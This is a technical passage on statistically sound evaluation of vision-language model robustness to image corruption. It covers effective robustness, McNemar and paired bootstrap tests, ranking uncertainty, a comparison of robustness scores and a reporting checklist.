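β is the corrupted accuracy that an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy would reach. The team tested 204 image classifiers and estimated β by fitting a line through the 78 that had no special robustness training. They illustrate the problem with one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores only one point higher on the harder images, although it started ten points ahead.

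A straight line through the 13 Bench-C models is

expected corrupted accuracy = 4.1 + 0.78 × clean accuracy

in percentage points. Clean accuracy alone accounts for 98% of the variation in corrupted accuracy, so most of what the corrupted scores measure is how good the models were to begin with. The last column of the Bench-C table gives each model's distance from the line. SAIL-VL, which is only sixth by drop, comes out best at +2.3 points, and Idefics3 comes out worst at −1.4. Qwen2.5-VL is one point below the line, which is unremarkable for a model with the largest drop in the table.

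These distances are small, and some are probably noise. With 849 questions, the standard error of a typical model's drop could be as high as 1.4 points, so only SAIL-VL stands out at all. The line was also fitted to the same models that are measured against it. A straight line suits accuracies between 35% and 67% but can't hold near 0% or 100%, which is one reason to fit it on a scale that stretches out the extremes, as Taori and colleagues do.

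A model can also have high effective robustness and still not be worth using. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on one set of video frames. On the same frames, the ResNet-50 versions of these classifiers were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same network without that training. Their accuracy had less room to fall because the training had already lowered it. The team also found that robustness to artificial damage was at best a weak predictor of robustness to naturally different images, so even a fair ranking on software-made blur may not hold for real photos.

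### Testing whether a drop is real

Before comparing two drops, a tester needs to know whether each one could be chance. The clean and corrupted answers belong to the same questions, so the right test uses only the questions whose mark changed. If corruption made no overall difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how lopsided they are:

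statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

where b is the number of answers that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

Model A: (20 − 2)² / 22 = 14.7, p ≈ 0.0001

Model B: (15 − 9)² / 24 = 1.5, p ≈ 0.22

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this lopsided if corruption had no effect. Model A's drop is unlikely to be chance. Model B's 6-point drop could easily be chance, although that doesn't mean its true drop is zero. The 95% confidence interval for Model B runs from a gain of 3.5 points to a loss of 15.5. If its true drop were 6 points and answers kept changing at the same rate, a test would need about 520 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

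Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The plain version above exceeded its intended 5% false-alarm rate in 29% of the scenarios, but never went above 5.4%. A variant called the mid-p test never exceeded 5% and was almost as good at finding real differences. It gives p = 0.23 for model B. The paper advises against the widely taught "continuity-corrected" version because it misses too many real differences.

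*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) used the corrected version in a real blur test. Two models, a compressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M, answered 100 questions that both had got right on clean images. Each got 97 right after blurring. Erol reports "equal degradation", but the confidence interval for each drop runs from 0 to 7 points, and the interval for the ratio between the two drops runs from 0 to 5. The test therefore can't rule out that one model is several times as fragile as the other.

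Erol then ran the uncompressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same images. It scored 97 both before and after blurring, which Erol takes as a sign that compression makes the model more sensitive to blur. A simpler explanation is that Erol had picked questions the compressed version got right, so that version's score could not rise after blurring, while the uncompressed version could gain points on questions it had missed. The two versions scored the same on the blurred images.

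### Testing whether one model is more robust than another

Showing that model A's drop is larger than model B's requires a test of the difference between them, which is 18 − 6 = 12 points. It isn't enough that A's drop is statistically significant and B's isn't. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the difference has a standard error of about 6.5 points and a 95% interval from −0.8 to 24.8. The interval includes zero, so even a threefold difference in drops is borderline with 100 questions.

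Questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for others, and a paired analysis uses this to compare models more precisely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference between models on each question and then the standard error of those differences. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to separate them, but by only 8 points for a paired test. Averaging several answers per question lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points, because much of the noise comes from models answering the same question differently each time.

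The paired bootstrap does the same job for any score, including ratios that have no convenient formula:

1. Draw 100 questions at random from the 100 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, take all of its marks together: both models, clean and corrupted.
3. Recompute the score for each model and the difference between them.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

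Pairing two models' marks on each item preserves the difficulty they share. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of a language task without images, notes that a paired test can reliably order two systems whose confidence intervals overlap, and that the opposite can also happen.

To estimate the standard error, the tester should resample questions rather than individual corrupted images. Bench-C repeats each question 95 times. If a model got the same score on all 95 versions of a question, treating them as independent would make the standard error almost ten times too small. Miller found a similar problem in a reading test with many questions per passage, where the formula that assumes independence gave a standard error a third of the correct size. When several questions share an image, the tester should resample the original images instead.

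Ranking the models in every bootstrap round also shows how settled the order is. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) did this for a programming benchmark with 173 entries and 500 tasks. The two tied leaders each came first in only about 30% of the rounds, and 13 entries belonged in the top group. The leaders' score of 79.2% was probably 0.9 points too high, since the top-ranked model has usually had some luck. The model with the smallest drop in a corruption test benefits in the same way. This could matter when margins are small, as in Bench-C, where Falcon2 beats Emu3 by a tenth of a point.

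In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), bootstrap rank intervals were often too narrow, so they contained the true rank less often than their stated confidence level. Xu and colleagues draw fewer tasks in each bootstrap round than the benchmark contains, which handles near-ties better. Testing many settings at once also produces false alarms. Testing 95 corrupted settings at the 5% level should produce nearly five on average, even if corruption has no effect. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after allowing for the number of comparisons.

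### The two example models under every score

This table lists the scores that can be computed from the counts for models A and B. The last column treats the two models' errors as unrelated. "Yes" means the gap is more than 2.5 standard errors, "borderline" means about two, and "no" means well below two.

| Score | Model A | Model B | More robust | Clear with 100 questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
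| Corrupted accuracy | 72% | 54% | A | Yes |
| Corrupted score, minus 1 per wrong answer | 0.44 | 0.08 | A | Yes |
| Corruption error, with B as baseline | 61% | 100% | A | Yes |
| R-Bench's relative score | 0.70 | 0.45 | A | Yes |
| Retention | 77.8% | 75.0% | A | No |
| Drop over visual gain | 36% | 40% | A | No |
| Drop | 18 points | 6 points | B | Borderline |
| Relative corruption error, with B as baseline | 300% | 100% | B | Borderline |
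| Rise in errors, relative to clean errors | 180% | 15% | B | Borderline |
| Relative drop | 20% | 10% | B | No |
| Accuracy ratio | 0.80 | 0.90 | B | No |
| Answer agreement | 73% | 75% | B | No |

Six scores favour A and six favour B. The four clear results all favour A and depend heavily on the model's accuracy. The scores meant to isolate the effect of corruption either favour B by a margin that might be due to chance or don't distinguish between the models. Effective robustness is left out because it requires fitting a line through results from many models, and RAS and calibration error are left out because they require the models' confidence in their answers.

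### A reporting checklist

A reader can recompute most of these scores, and test the differences, if a report on a corruption test includes:

- the number of questions in each of the four outcomes (right on both images, only on the clean one, only on the corrupted one, or neither), for each model, corruption and severity
- clean accuracy, corrupted accuracy and the drop side by side, with the formula for any ratio or index
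- accuracy without the image, and what the model received in its place
- the exact prompt, the answer format and the layout of any options
- the matching rule, or the judge's version, prompt and cut-off, with human checks done separately on clean-image and corrupted-image answers
- how many questions each model declined in each condition, and how the score treated them
- agreement between two runs on the clean images, or between the clean images and slightly shifted copies if the model always gives the same answer
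- the settings of each corruption and its weight in any average
- the number of separate questions and images, with confidence intervals from resampling those and not the corrupted copies
- for a ranking, the number of models compared and which neighbours a paired test can separate
- the mark for every answer, as a file, so that other people can run the paired tests themselves
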